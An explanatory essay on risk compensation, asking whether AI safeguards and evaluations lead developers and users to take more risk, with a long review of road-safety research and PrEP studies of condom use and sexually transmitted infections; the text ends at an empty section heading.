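# Do visible safety measures lead AI developers and users to take more risk?

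## What is risk compensation, and what would it look like in AI?

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk when they believe a protection has made them safer. The idea developed in road safety. Vrolix's literature review, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (2006), traces it to a 1938 paper by Gibson and Crooks. They argued that better brakes shorten a car's stopping distance, but drivers soon learn the new distance and leave the same relative margin as before. In a 2000 lecture surveying the subject for injury-prevention specialists, James Hedlund said that people "use up" the additional safety.

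In AI, both the companies that build systems and the people who use them might take more risk because of safety measures. Developers add safeguards to their models to make bad outcomes less likely or less harmful. These include filters, automated checks on what an AI agent does, and refusals, in which a model declines a request because it looks harmful. Developers also run safety evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. A company might release a stronger model because its safeguards look good, and a user might stop checking an agent's work because a filter is in place. This riskier behaviour would then offset some of the protection against accidents.

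Risk compensation, by definition, involves a belief that one is safer. *Give PrEP a chance* (Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina, 2019), an article on PrEP (pre-exposure prophylaxis, a medicine that HIV-negative people take to prevent HIV infection), distinguishes it from disinhibition. A disinhibited person, such as someone who is drunk, may take a risk because they have stopped caring about it, whether or not they have any protection.

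### How much of the protection is lost

The harm to expect from an activity is the exposure to it multiplied by the risk of each use:

expected harm = exposure × risk per use

Exposure means how much, how widely or how boldly people use something. In the simplest case it is a number of uses, and a bold use can count as several: a task whose failure would do five times the damage adds as much expected harm as five ordinary tasks. A safeguard lowers the risk per use. If exposure then grows, harm falls by less than the engineers predicted, and the offset is the share of the predicted reduction that disappears:

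offset = (predicted reduction − actual reduction) ÷ predicted reduction

Suppose people use an AI system 100 times, with a 2% risk of harm each time. The expected number of harms is 2. If a safeguard halves the risk to 1%, the predicted reduction is 1 harm, but the actual reduction depends on how much people use the system afterwards.

| Uses after the safeguard | Expected harms | Change from the original 2 | Offset |
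|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | −1 | 0% |
| 150 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 50% |
| 200 | 2 | none | 100% |
| 250 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 150% |

Compensation between 0% and 100% is partial, and the safeguard still reduces harm. At 100%, compensation is full, and harm is the same as before. Above 100%, the safeguard increases harm.

The stronger a safeguard is, the more behaviour has to change to cancel its effect. If a measure halves the risk per use, doubling use brings total risk back to where it started. Use would have to rise tenfold to fully offset a measure that removes 90% of the risk, but only by 11% to offset one that removes 10%.

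Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, wrote the same relation with a single feedback number, f:

actual change in safety = (1 + f) × expected change in safety

The offset is −f, so an f of −0.5 is an offset of 50%. A positive f means that people became more careful. Evans thought this slightly more likely than the reverse for compulsory seat belts, perhaps because fastening the belt reminds a driver that crashes happen. Evans disliked calling f "risk compensation" because the term implies a cause, when f is only the gap between forecast and outcome. The objection is fair, since half of an expected benefit can fail to appear because people took more risk or because the engineers' forecast was too optimistic.

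An experiment that Evans ran with Herman in 1976 tested causation more directly. Drivers in a stationary car judged the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car, with their own car's acceleration set to either normal or restricted. Normal acceleration would have given them 0.50 seconds more margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. This offset 74% of the added margin, though the experiment did not measure the effect on crashes.

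### A lower price or a fixed target?

Economists explain risk compensation by treating risk like a price. In the model behind Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of American car-safety rules, drivers want what he called driving intensity (speed, thrills, less effort spent on care), but more of it brings a higher risk of death. A safety device reduces the risk added by each extra bit of speed. Just as people tend to buy more of something when its price falls, drivers then go faster, which offsets some of the protection.

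How much of the safety gain a driver gives back depends on the driver's preferences, and Vrolix notes that Peltzman's theory does not predict the amount. The rational driver whom Evans describes splits the gain, arriving a little sooner and a little safer. But price theory alone does not keep the offset below 100%, because a price cut can lead a keen enough buyer to spend more in total than before. Preferences also differ between people. Dulisse (1997), in *Methodological issues in testing the hypothesis of risk compensation*, describes people as seeking a preferred combination of risk and reward, and adds that not all of them will compensate. An average offset of 50% could therefore mean that everyone gave back half of the benefit, or that half of them gave back all of it and the rest gave back none.

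Risk homeostasis is a much stronger claim. *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (Wilde, 1982) argues that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk its members are willing to accept. People keep comparing the risk they feel with the risk they accept, so drivers speed up when they feel safer than they need to and slow down when they feel less safe. On this theory, a safety device that doesn't change the accepted level of risk has no lasting effect, because changes in behavior eventually offset about 100% of its benefit. Only measures that lower the accepted level, such as rewards for drivers who have not crashed, would have a lasting benefit.

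Writers often run the two accounts together. *Risk*, a book by the geographer John Adams, attaches the name "risk compensation" to the thermostat idea. The confusion has also reached AI research. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of safety interventions in groups of interacting language models, introduces Wilde's theory and then gives as its standard example a *partial* offset from seat-belt laws, which it attributes to Peltzman. (Peltzman's own conclusion was that regulation had not lowered the death rate at all.)

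A partial offset is evidence against risk homeostasis, the idea that people adjust their behavior to keep risk at a fixed target. If a safeguard cuts expected harms from 2 to 1 and bolder use brings them back to 1.5, people have settled for less risk than they accepted before. Under homeostasis, they would have kept taking more risk until expected harms returned to 2. Even a single finding of a 100% offset would not establish homeostasis, because the price model allows that value too. Establishing it would take repeated findings of full compensation across quite different protections, after people have had time to adjust.

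Defenders of risk homeostasis theory reply that people can restore their old level of risk only where their surroundings let them. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes reports a simulator study designed to give drivers that freedom, in which they overcompensated on some specific behaviours. This is evidence of strong compensation under favourable conditions, but it does little to explain the long-run figures that Evans cites. American road deaths per distance travelled were over 900% higher in 1921 than in 1988, which is hard to reconcile with any stable target level of risk. One can still say that drivers *feel* as much risk as their grandparents did, but without a way to measure that feeling, the theory becomes untestable.

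### Moral hazard, crowding out and selection

Three other things produce similar patterns, and discussions of AI risk can easily mistake them for compensation.

Moral hazard is a term from nineteenth-century insurance. *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, 2021) explains that economists use it for the added risk that arises when insurance changes people's behaviour in ways the insurer does not detect. Its example is an owner who skips expensive fire protection because the building is insured. The owner takes less care because the policy moves the loss to someone else, without making a fire less likely. By contrast, a driver who speeds up because of a seat belt is still exposed to harm in a crash.

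In crowding out, one person's safety work replaces another's. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* makes this point about proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. If talk of them weakens efforts to cut emissions, one remedy has displaced another, and "moral hazard" is the wrong name for it. The same thing happens in AI when a developer cuts its own safety work because outside researchers have published good methods. In the example above, suppose the outsiders' work should have halved the risk to 1%, but the developer's cuts leave it at 1.5%. With use unchanged at 100, expected harms are 1.5. Anyone who counted only harms would record an offset of 50%, even though nobody had used the system more often or more boldly.

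Selection occurs when people who already take more risk seek out protection, so the two appear together even though the protection did not cause the risk-taking. Evans mentions German insurance data in which cars with anti-lock brakes crashed more often than similar cars without them, possibly because riskier drivers chose to buy the system. Hoy (2023) examined both selection and risk compensation for airbags and brakes, using data that link a car's equipment to its owner's insurance record, because a raw comparison mixes the two effects. In the 1976 acceleration experiment, the same people drove under both settings, so selection cannot explain the result. A comparison between companies that adopt many AI safeguards and companies that adopt few cannot rule out selection, since the companies with the most dangerous models have the most reason to adopt safeguards.

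### When more use is the benefit

At 200 uses in the example, the offset is 100%, but people get twice as many uses with the same 2 harms as before. If those uses are worth having, people may be better off, and letting them do more may have been the safeguard's purpose. Rojas Castro and colleagues make this argument for PrEP, counting relief from the fear of HIV and a more fulfilling sex life among its benefits, as well as the infections it prevents. Reynolds argues similarly in *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation concern* that climate engineering could still bring a net gain if people cut emissions less in response.

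So we cannot conclude from the offset alone that a protection was a mistake. We also need to know the value of the added use and, as Jebari and colleagues stress, which other measures could hold the behaviour in check. The argument from benefits is weaker when some people get the benefits and others suffer the harms. Peltzman, for example, reported that road deaths shifted from drivers to pedestrians, who gain nothing when drivers go faster.

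### What would count in AI

A developer compensates if a safeguard leads it to release a model earlier, give more people access, loosen the limits on how they may use it, or release a more capable model than it otherwise would have. It is hard to show that the safeguard caused the change, because developers release stronger models every few months anyway. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could lead to catastrophe, lists evaluation, access, safety margins and the timing of deployment among the things that competition may affect, and compensation would change much the same decisions. An early release may therefore be due entirely to a rival's announcement. To identify compensation, we would have to know what the same developer would have done at the same moment without the safeguard, which no one can observe directly.

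Users who compensate for risk would check an AI system's output less, hand over more of a job, or trust the system with tasks where mistakes would do more harm. They could also do these things for other reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount what contradicts it. It cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Neither effect is risk compensation, which would require people to check less in response to learning of a safeguard.

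Safety evaluations need separate treatment because a test doesn't reduce risk by itself. The predicted reduction is zero, so the offset has no meaning. If a reassuring result leads a company to widen access, any harm from the added use is extra harm, which has to be weighed against the benefits of that use. A worrying result can instead prompt restraint. The danger is that people will feel safer than the facts justify. The psychologist Klebelsberg put this danger at the centre of a model of traffic safety. In Vrolix's account of the model, safety declines when people's sense of safety increases by more than their actual safety.

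Vrolix also describes a checklist by Hedlund that suggests where to look first. People are likely to compensate for a measure if they notice it, it affects them, they have a motive to change what they do, and they are free to do so. Developers meet all four conditions, since they know their own safeguards, earn money from wider use and largely set their own release dates. Many users don't, because they can't rely on a filter they have never heard of, though anyone who receives a refusal can see it. The checklist comes from road safety and doesn't estimate how large the effect is, so evidence of compensation in AI would still have to be found.

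A reckless driver is usually among the first to get hurt, and fear of injury limits how much safety the driver will trade away. An AI developer could lose revenue and reputation, and perhaps face a lawsuit, but if its model helps someone commit fraud or build a weapon, the injury falls largely on strangers. Choices that are sensible for each developer can therefore add up to a bad outcome for everyone else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes this as a general worry about competition. Because of this difference in who gets hurt, modest offsets among drivers are a poor guide to offsets among AI companies.

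The dispute over PrEP is a useful model for measuring risk compensation. The drug prevents HIV but not chlamydia, gonorrhoea or syphilis, so riskier behaviour can show up as more of those infections. The dispute also shows how such studies go wrong, because Rojas Castro and colleagues rule out on ethical grounds the trial that would settle the question, in which one group would believe in the protection and another would believe that it does not work.

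## Did people taking PrEP use condoms less and catch more infections?

Oral PrEP is usually a daily tablet of two antiviral drugs, tenofovir and emtricitabine. The drugs stop HIV from copying itself, so someone who has enough of them in the body when exposed is very unlikely to become infected. Unlike PrEP, condoms also reduce the risk of bacterial infections such as chlamydia, gonorrhoea and syphilis, so someone who replaces condoms with PrEP loses that protection.

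In the earlier formula, PrEP lowers the risk of HIV per sexual act, and exposure is how often people have sex without a condom, with how many partners and with whom. Researchers can ask about exposure, but people may give the answer they think a clinician wants to hear. Laboratory tests for sexually transmitted infections (STIs) don't rely on those answers. Rectal infections are especially informative because they suggest receptive anal sex without a condom, which carries a high risk of HIV. STI counts still measure behaviour imperfectly, since they also depend on how often people get tested and how common the infections are among their partners.

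### The blinded trials

From the start, one argument against PrEP was that people taking it might use condoms less. *Challenges and opportunities for oral pre-exposure prophylaxis* (Molina, Pintado and colleagues, 2013) describes a French survey of men who have sex with men in which up to 27% thought they might stop using condoms if PrEP became available, and 42% thought they might use them less. It also cites an American model in which a 20% fall in condom use could more than cancel PrEP's benefit (an offset above 100%) and increase new HIV infections by 4%.

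The first trials did not support these fears. Molina and colleagues reviewed six large placebo-controlled trials of daily PrEP, and reported that no PrEP trial to date had found evidence of riskier sexual behaviour. One of the six, iPrEx, enrolled 2,499 men who have sex with men and transgender women in six countries. HIV infections were 44% lower on the drug than on placebo. *Evaluating the impact of policies recommending PrEP to subpopulations*, a later analysis of the trial, reports 48 infections on the drug and 83 on placebo.

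Marcus, Glidden and colleagues (2013), in *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial*, looked for compensation by using what the participants believed. Twelve weeks into the trial, staff asked them which group they thought they were in. Among people who had not been having receptive anal sex without a condom, those who thought they were on the drug were no more likely to start than those who thought they were on placebo. The risk ratio was 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 0.6 to 1.4. Both groups reported fewer partners and more condom use as the trial went on. Syphilis fell in both arms too, from about 6 new cases per 100 person-years in the first year to 3.9 in the third. (A hundred person-years is 100 people followed for one year, or the equivalent.)

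People who believed they were on the drug had already reported more partners, 12.8 against 7.7 over three months, before they took any tablets. Researchers who asked about partners only at the end could easily have mistaken the difference for an effect of PrEP.

iPrEx is weaker evidence against compensation than it looks, because few participants had much reason to feel protected. About 65% said they did not know which group they were in. Only 177 of the 2,205 who answered, or 8%, thought both that they were receiving the drug and that it was highly effective. Everyone also received monthly counselling on reducing risk. Comparing the drug arm with the placebo arm doesn't help, since blinding is meant to give both arms the same beliefs. For this reason *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* rejects the standard comparisons in placebo-controlled trials as a way of assessing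 risk compensation.

### PROUD

A better test needs one group of people who know they are taking PrEP and another who know they are not. PROUD, an open-label trial in England, had both. In *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 275 men to start PrEP immediately and 269 to wait a year. All of them had recently had anal sex without a condom and expected to do so again. The difference in HIV infections between the groups therefore measures the combined effect of the drug and any extra risk the men took because they were on it.

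Three men in the immediate group and 20 in the deferred group acquired HIV. These are rates of 1.2 and 9.0 infections per 100 person-years, a reduction of 86%. In October 2014 the trial's steering committee asked the clinics to offer PrEP to everyone still waiting. The three infected men in the immediate group seem not to have been taking the tablets at the time. One had probably caught HIV before starting, and another had received no tablets since enrolment. The third fell ill about nine months after his last prescription, for 90 tablets.

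The STI results were much closer:

| Infection | Started PrEP at once | Waited a year | Adjusted odds ratio (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bacterial STI | 57% | 50% | 1.07 (0.78–1.46) |
| Gonorrhoea | 39% | 37% | 0.86 (0.62–1.20) |
| Chlamydia | 30% | 22% | 1.27 (0.89–1.80) |
| Syphilis | 11% | 9% | 1.29 (0.79–2.10) |
| Rectal gonorrhoea or chlamydia | 36% | 32% | 1.00 (0.72–1.38) |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 50% corresponds to odds of 1 and 57% to odds of about 1.33. The ratio of these odds falls from 1.33 to 1.07 after adjustment for the immediate group's more frequent STI tests. PROUD offers no clear evidence of an increase in STIs, but it can't rule one out, because the interval from 0.78 to 1.46 is compatible with both a modest fall and a substantial rise.

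The men's own reports suggest that some of them took more risk because they were taking PrEP. After a year, the two groups had similar numbers of anal sex partners overall, but 21% of the immediate group reported receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners in the previous 90 days, compared with 12% of the deferred group. These figures come from a single questionnaire that 406 men returned. McCormack and colleagues had planned to track behaviour monthly, but too few participants filled in the questionnaires and diaries.

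Compensation would plausibly show up at this end of the range. Every man in the trial was already having sex without condoms, so hardly anyone could start because of PrEP. But they could do it more often or with more people, and a minority apparently did.

### The pooled results

*Effects of Pre-exposure Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection* (Traeger, Schroeder and colleagues, 2018) combined PROUD with 16 observational studies, all open-label. Most of the observational studies compared people before and after they started PrEP. The STI figures come from eight of the 17 studies, with 4,388 participants. The odds of an STI diagnosis were 1.24 times as high with PrEP as without it (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.54), just short of statistical significance. For rectal chlamydia, the odds ratio was 1.59 (1.19 to 2.13), which was statistically significant.

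The increase was larger in later studies. In those that finished collecting data in 2016 or later, the odds ratio for any STI was 1.47 (1.05 to 2.05). Traeger and colleagues suggest that people had come to trust PrEP more. That explanation fits the theory well, since people should compensate only for protection they believe in. But the kind of person who sought PrEP may also have changed over those years, and comparing early studies with late ones cannot separate the two explanations.

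Thirteen of the studies included data on sexual behaviour, but their measures differed too much to pool. None found a significant rise in the share of participants who had *any* sex without a condom, but several found that participants had more of it. In a Seattle programme, the share who never used condoms rose from 10% to 24% over nine months. At a clinic in Rhode Island, the average number of condomless sex partners rose from 2.0 to 3.3 in six months.

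Responses also varied from person to person. Among 188 PrEP users in San Francisco, 41% were using condoms less after six months, 56% had not changed and 3% were using them more. 11% had more partners than before and 15% had fewer. Average risk can therefore rise even when most users don't change their behavior.

*The impact of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis on bacterial sexually transmitted infection occurrence* (2024), a meta-analysis of 23 studies and 11,776 men who have sex with men, gives more precise estimates. After men started PrEP, STIs of any kind occurred 1.15 times as often as before (1.04 to 1.26). The ratio was 1.17 for gonorrhoea, 1.31 for chlamydia and 0.99 for syphilis.

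The estimate may have fallen from 1.24 in the first meta-analysis to 1.15 in the second only because they used different measures. The first pooled odds ratios. The second, published in 2024, pooled ratios of rates and proportions, which are closer to 1 than odds ratios when an outcome is common. In PROUD, for example, the proportions were 57% and 50%, which gives a ratio of 1.14, while the unadjusted odds ratio was 1.33.

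The syphilis result is puzzling, because more sex without condoms should spread syphilis too. Its interval is wide (0.72 to 1.37), so the studies may have missed a moderate increase.

### Who caught the extra infections?

*Association of HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis With Incidence of Sexually Transmitted Infections* (Traeger, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2019) reports on PrEPX, a study that followed 2,981 PrEP users in the Australian state of Victoria for an average of 1.1 years. Nearly all of them were gay or bisexual men. Clinicians diagnosed 2,928 infections, or 91.9 per 100 person-years. Just over half of the participants had none, and the 25% who had two or more accounted for 76% of all the infections.

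Some of this concentration is due to chance. If everyone had faced the same risk and infections had occurred at random, about 26% of participants would still have had two or more, accounting for roughly 63% of all infections. But only about 37% would have had no infections, whereas 52% actually had none, so some men were at much higher risk than others.

For 1,378 participants, the researchers also had test results from before enrolment. Among these men the STI rate rose from 69.5 to 98.4 per 100 person-years, and most of the increase was among those new to PrEP:

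| Participants | STIs per 100 person-years, year before enrolment | STIs per 100 person-years, during the study | Rate ratio | Ratio corrected for testing frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to PrEP (837) | 55.1 | 94.2 | 1.71 | 1.21 (1.06–1.39) |
| Already using PrEP (541) | 92.4 | 104.1 | 1.13 | 1.05 (0.92–1.19) |
| All (1,378) | 69.5 | 98.4 | 1.41 | 1.12 (1.02–1.23) |

This is what we would expect if starting PrEP changes behaviour, because the men already using it had already had time to adjust. Those men also had a much higher STI rate in the year before enrolment. PrEP may have raised that rate, or men at higher risk may have been the first to seek PrEP. The study had no comparison group without PrEP, and Traeger and colleagues do not conclude that PrEP caused the increase.

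Number of partners predicted infection better than condom use did. After adjustment for other behaviour, men who had more than 50 anal sex partners in six months had 2.53 times the STI risk of men with one to five. Men who never used condoms with casual partners had 1.31 times the risk of men who always used them. The interval (0.88 to 1.97) includes both no difference and a near doubling of risk, so this is poor evidence that condoms don't matter. Traeger and colleagues suggest that starting PrEP may coincide with unmeasured changes, such as a move into larger sexual networks. If so, studies that ask only about condoms would miss part of the risk compensation.

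Later research gives some reason to think that STI rates among PrEP users need not keep rising. *A Prospective Incidence Study on Sexually Transmitted Infections and HIV* (Jansen, Crowell and colleagues, 2026), known as BRAHMS, followed 1,017 men in seven German cities between 2018 and 2021 and tested them every three months, whether or not they took PrEP. PrEP users had 1.29 times the odds of an STI (interval 1.05 to 1.58), even after adjusting for partner numbers and drug use. Yet between the three-month and twelve-month visits, new chlamydia infections fell by 24% and new gonorrhoea infections by 26%, while PrEP use in the group grew.

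Jansen and colleagues attribute the decline to regular testing and treatment, without which more than 80% of the infections would have gone undetected. They add that their results agree with a large study of Australian PrEP users after the drug became available nationwide, but differ from earlier projects in which STIs increased. The German decline is fragile, however, because all of it came in the final quarter. At nine months, both infections were slightly more common than at three.

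### Women and African programmes

Most studies so far have been of gay and bisexual men in rich countries. Studies of women in Africa have found little or no risk compensation, though some used weaker measures.

Female sex workers on PrEP have an unusually direct motive to use condoms less, because clients pay more for sex without one. Toh, Lépine and colleagues (*Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, 2025) randomly assigned 500 sex workers in Dakar, Senegal, to immediate or delayed referral for PrEP. Three to eight months later, 46% of the immediate group and 11% of the delayed group were taking it. Women in the immediate group were 11 percentage points more likely to report using a condom with each of their last three clients (0.8 to 21.2).

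That result is based on the women's own reports and covers only 308 of the 500 women. The researchers also used an indirect method, in which each woman said how many statements on a list were true without saying which ones. In the delayed group, estimated condom use was about 15 points lower with this method than with direct questions, so some women were probably overstating their condom use. The estimated effect of referral was still positive with the indirect method, but no longer statistically significant.

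Beliefs about PrEP may help explain why these women did not use condoms less. Of the 97 who were taking PrEP, only 38% thought they would be very unlikely to get HIV from sex with an infected person if they relied on PrEP alone, compared with 91% if they also used a condom. People who think condoms add to PrEP's protection have good reason to keep using both, but this could change if they come to trust PrEP more.

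*Oral preexposure prophylaxis use and the risk of bacterial sexually transmitted infections* (Mukasa, Kinuthia and colleagues, 2026) used laboratory tests to track infections in 650 women at elevated risk of HIV who attended family planning clinics in western Kenya, 389 of whom chose to start PrEP at enrolment. Over a year, 19.2% of the women who started PrEP had chlamydia or gonorrhoea, against 18.9% of those who declined. Sex without a condom was about equally common in both groups, but about nine in ten women reported it throughout, so condom use had little room to fall. Women on PrEP reported new partners more often during the study, but they had also done so at enrolment (12% against 7%). This suggests that the difference reflects who chose PrEP at least as much as riskier behaviour in response to it.

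The largest increase in condom use was in a national programme in Kenya. Manguro, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Increased condom use among key populations using oral PrEP in Kenya*, analysed records from 80 health facilities. In the first three months on PrEP, the share reporting consistent condom use rose from 69% to 87% among female sex workers and from 65% to 91% among men who have sex with men. The programme provided counselling and condoms as well as PrEP, and these may have raised condom use regardless of any effect of PrEP itself.

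But these figures cover only the people who stayed in the programme for three months (22% of the sex workers and 17% of the men). Nobody knows how condom use changed among those who left. Participants also reported their condom use to the same clinicians who were advising them to use condoms, so some of the reported increase may not be real.

### People who do not take PrEP

PrEP could also affect people who never take it. In their meta-analysis, Traeger and colleagues mention the worry that condoms will become less acceptable in whole communities as PrEP spreads. A man without PrEP might then find it harder to insist on a condom, and studies of PrEP users would not capture his added risk.

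PrEP could also reduce STIs. The PrEPX researchers cite a modelling study in which PrEP users take more risk and catch more STIs, but fewer people in the wider gay and bisexual population become infected because frequent testing means infections are found and treated quickly. National STI totals are a poor way to tell whether PrEP increases or reduces infections. As Mukasa and colleagues point out, STIs were already increasing before PrEP arrived, so a continued rise would not show that PrEP was responsible.

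### The net effect on HIV

Changes in behaviour did not come close to cancelling PrEP's protection against HIV. The 86% reduction in PROUD already includes the effect of any risk compensation. If a drug cut the risk per act by 86%, exposure would have to rise about sevenfold to cancel that benefit. If exposure rose by 15%, in line with the 2024 estimate for STIs, total risk would still fall by 84%, so the extra exposure would offset about 2% of the drug's protection. Even if exposure doubled, it would offset only 16%. STIs are a rough measure of exposure to HIV, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change this conclusion.

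People who take the tablets irregularly get less protection, so a smaller increase in risk-taking can cancel it out. In iPrEx, only about half of those assigned to the drug had detectable levels of it in their blood. A 79% rise in exposure would have erased the trial's 44% reduction in HIV. Someone who stops taking PrEP but keeps any riskier habits they formed on it could end up at higher risk than before they started, so it matters what happened to the roughly four in five people who left the Kenyan programme within three months.

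For people who keep taking PrEP, risk compensation probably leads to more STIs other than HIV. PROUD's immediate group had 7.8 fewer HIV infections per 100 person-years than the deferred group. In PrEPX, STI diagnoses rose by 28.9 per 100 person-years, or by about 8 after correcting for testing. Comparing the two studies gives a rough estimate of one to four extra STIs for each HIV infection prevented. The ratio would be higher where HIV is rarer than it was among the men in PROUD, because PrEP would prevent fewer HIV infections.

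HIV requires lifelong treatment, while antibiotics can cure chlamydia, gonorrhoea and syphilis. Most people would accept more of these curable infections in return for less HIV, though frequent antibiotic treatment may encourage resistant bacteria, and some of the extra infections reach partners who had no say. The size of these harms depends on how many of the extra infections PrEP caused.

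## Why do the PrEP studies disagree about cause?

Researchers broadly agree that people on PrEP catch many STIs, but they disagree about whether PrEP is the reason. Published estimates of the STI rate on PrEP range from about a fifth of the rate off it to more than twice that rate. The estimate also changes a lot within a single study when the researchers change one step of the analysis, so differences between the people studied can't explain all of the variation.

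### Did people know they were protected?

Comparing the two arms of a blinded trial can't show whether risk compensation occurs, because participants don't know whether they are protected. The European Medicines Agency took this view in 2012, according to *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis*.

In iPrEx, Marcus and colleagues compared participants by what they believed they were taking, and did so again after participants stopped the tablets. If feeling protected leads people to take more risk, losing the protection should make them more careful. Eight weeks after stopping, the share reporting receptive anal sex without a condom had fallen from 26.4% to 22.5%. But those who thought they had been on the drug were no more likely to cut back than those who thought they had been on placebo (risk ratio 0.8, interval 0.5 to 1.3). This second comparison is limited because by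 then about 72% of participants said they did not know which group they were in.

Open-label studies remove this problem but often let people choose whether to take PrEP. Researchers later offered it openly to men from three earlier trials, including iPrEx. Men who accepted and men who declined reported about equal declines in partners and condomless sex. This is some evidence against compensation, though the two groups may have differed in ways the questionnaires did not record.

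People who know they have been given PrEP may not feel protected, either. *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* tested for traces of semen instead of relying on what women reported, and found no increase in unprotected sex. But depending on the visit, only 43% to 78% of the women said they had taken all their tablets in the previous week. The paper suggests that too few of them felt protected for compensation to occur. Women who take PrEP every day might respond differently.

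Like PROUD, most PrEP trials have left out men who always use condoms, so they cannot show whether these men stop using condoms once they can get PrEP.

### More tests find more infections

People on PrEP typically have an STI test every three months, which finds many infections that cause no symptoms.

Suppose 100 infections a year occur in a group of men, both before and after they start PrEP. Twenty are diagnosed because symptoms send the man to a clinic. Occasional check-ups find 30 of the other 80 before PrEP, and regular tests find 60 of them on PrEP. Diagnoses rise from 50 to 80, a ratio of 1.6, although nobody has changed his behaviour.

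In PrEPX, the Australian study, correcting for testing reduced the rate ratio from 1.41 to 1.12, which removed about 70% of the apparent increase. The correction uses a regression of roughly this form:

log(expected diagnoses) = log(time observed) + a + b × (on PrEP) + c × (tests per year)

The model estimates c from how diagnoses vary with testing across people and periods. It then compares time on PrEP with time off PrEP at the same testing rate, and e^b is the corrected ratio.

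This correction works well if people get tested for reasons unrelated to their risk. But a man may also get tested because he has symptoms or because a partner has told him about an infection. If he takes more risk on PrEP and gets tested more as a result, c partly reflects the extra risk, and the correction removes some infections caused by that risk as well as those found only because of extra testing.

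The correction for testing probably went too far in a Danish cohort that von Schreeb, Pedersen and colleagues describe in *Questioning risk compensation* (2024). Genital gonorrhoea was 1.66 times as common on PrEP as before it, but correcting for age and testing reduced this ratio to 0.66. Taken literally, men's risk of genital gonorrhoea fell by a third when they started PrEP, while their risk of rectal chlamydia rose by a quarter. Von Schreeb and colleagues suspect an overcorrection because genital gonorrhoea causes symptoms more often than the infections at other sites. Many men with symptoms would have gone to a clinic anyway, which left fewer hidden cases for extra testing to detect.

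Another approach is to look at the share of tests that come back positive. *Sexually transmitted infections among pre-exposure prophylaxis users in a Swedish multi-centre cohort* (Herder, Månsson and colleagues, 2025) followed 199 people. Chlamydia and gonorrhoea diagnoses rose by 56% on PrEP and testing rose by 75%, while the share of positive tests hardly changed (23.6% before, 21.2% after). This steady share could still hide a real increase in risk. Routine testing includes many people with no particular reason to expect an infection, so the share of positives should fall if risk stays the same.

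The better remedy is to test everyone on the same schedule. Jansen and colleagues did this in Germany and still found higher odds of an STI among PrEP users. But the groups differed at enrolment, when about 17% of the men on PrEP reported more than 50 casual partners in the past year, compared with 9% of the others. Adjusting for partner numbers helps, but men who choose PrEP may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure.

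### The Danish cohort

Comparing the same people before and after they start PrEP avoids bias from differences between users and non-users. But it introduces a timing problem, because people don't start PrEP at a random time.

The Danish cohort has unusually good data on timing. Von Schreeb and colleagues used Denmark's civil registration numbers to collect the STI tests that 1,326 PrEP users took in the capital region between January 2019 and June 2022. Of these users, 147 were already on PrEP at the start, so they contributed no data from before they began taking it. The researchers did not have to rely on anyone's memory, because the records showed the week in which each infection was detected.

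| Infection | Rate before PrEP | Rate on PrEP | Raw ratio | Corrected for age and testing | Same correction, last six months before PrEP left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any STI | 35.3 | 81.2 | 2.15 | 1.35 (1.18–1.56) | 1.91 (1.56–2.35) |
| Chlamydia | 15.3 | 35.4 | 2.25 | 1.23 (1.03–1.48) | 1.64 (1.26–2.14) |
| Gonorrhoea | 16.4 | 37.4 | 2.21 | 1.24 (1.04–1.47) | 1.79 (1.38–2.32) |
| Syphilis | 3.5 | 8.5 | 2.46 | 1.15 (0.76–1.72) | 1.83 (1.03–3.26) |

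The rates are per 100 person-years; the paper's abstract misprints the overall rates as per 100,000. The ratios come from a regression, so they differ slightly from one rate divided by the other.

Testing explains much of the raw increase, since the number of tests per person-year nearly tripled, but the size of the correction is uncertain. After the correction, the ratio for all STIs together (1.35) is higher than the ratio for any of the three infections separately. With simple rates, the combined ratio would have to fall between the separate ones. It can be higher here because the researchers fitted separate models for each infection and for the total. This inconsistency is a reason not to rely on the second decimal place.

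Next, the researchers lined up participants by PrEP start date and plotted chlamydia and gonorrhoea diagnoses by week. Diagnoses began to rise 10 to 20 weeks *before* PrEP. Von Schreeb and colleagues infer that people seek PrEP when their sex lives are already changing, for instance after a monogamous relationship ends.

They also saw a problem with their baseline. In Denmark, an STI in the previous 24 weeks can qualify a man for PrEP, so infections are more common than usual in the months just before he starts. When they left the six months before PrEP out of the baseline, the corrected ratio rose from 1.35 to 1.91.

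To see why, suppose a group's STI rate is 30 per 100 person-years for a year, rises to 60 in the six months before the group starts PrEP, and stays at 60 afterwards.

| Baseline | Rate before | Rate on PrEP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 months | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |
| First 12 months only | 30 | 60 | 2.0 |
| Last 6 months only | 60 | 60 | 1.0 |

All three ratios describe the same people correctly. Which one measures the effect of PrEP depends on what would have happened without it. If the riskier period would have continued anyway, PrEP had no effect and the correct ratio is 1.0. If the period would have ended after a few months but PrEP prolonged it, the correct ratio could approach 2.0. Researchers cannot tell from the infection records which of these happened, because nobody can observe the same men without PrEP.

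### Does the Danish conclusion follow?

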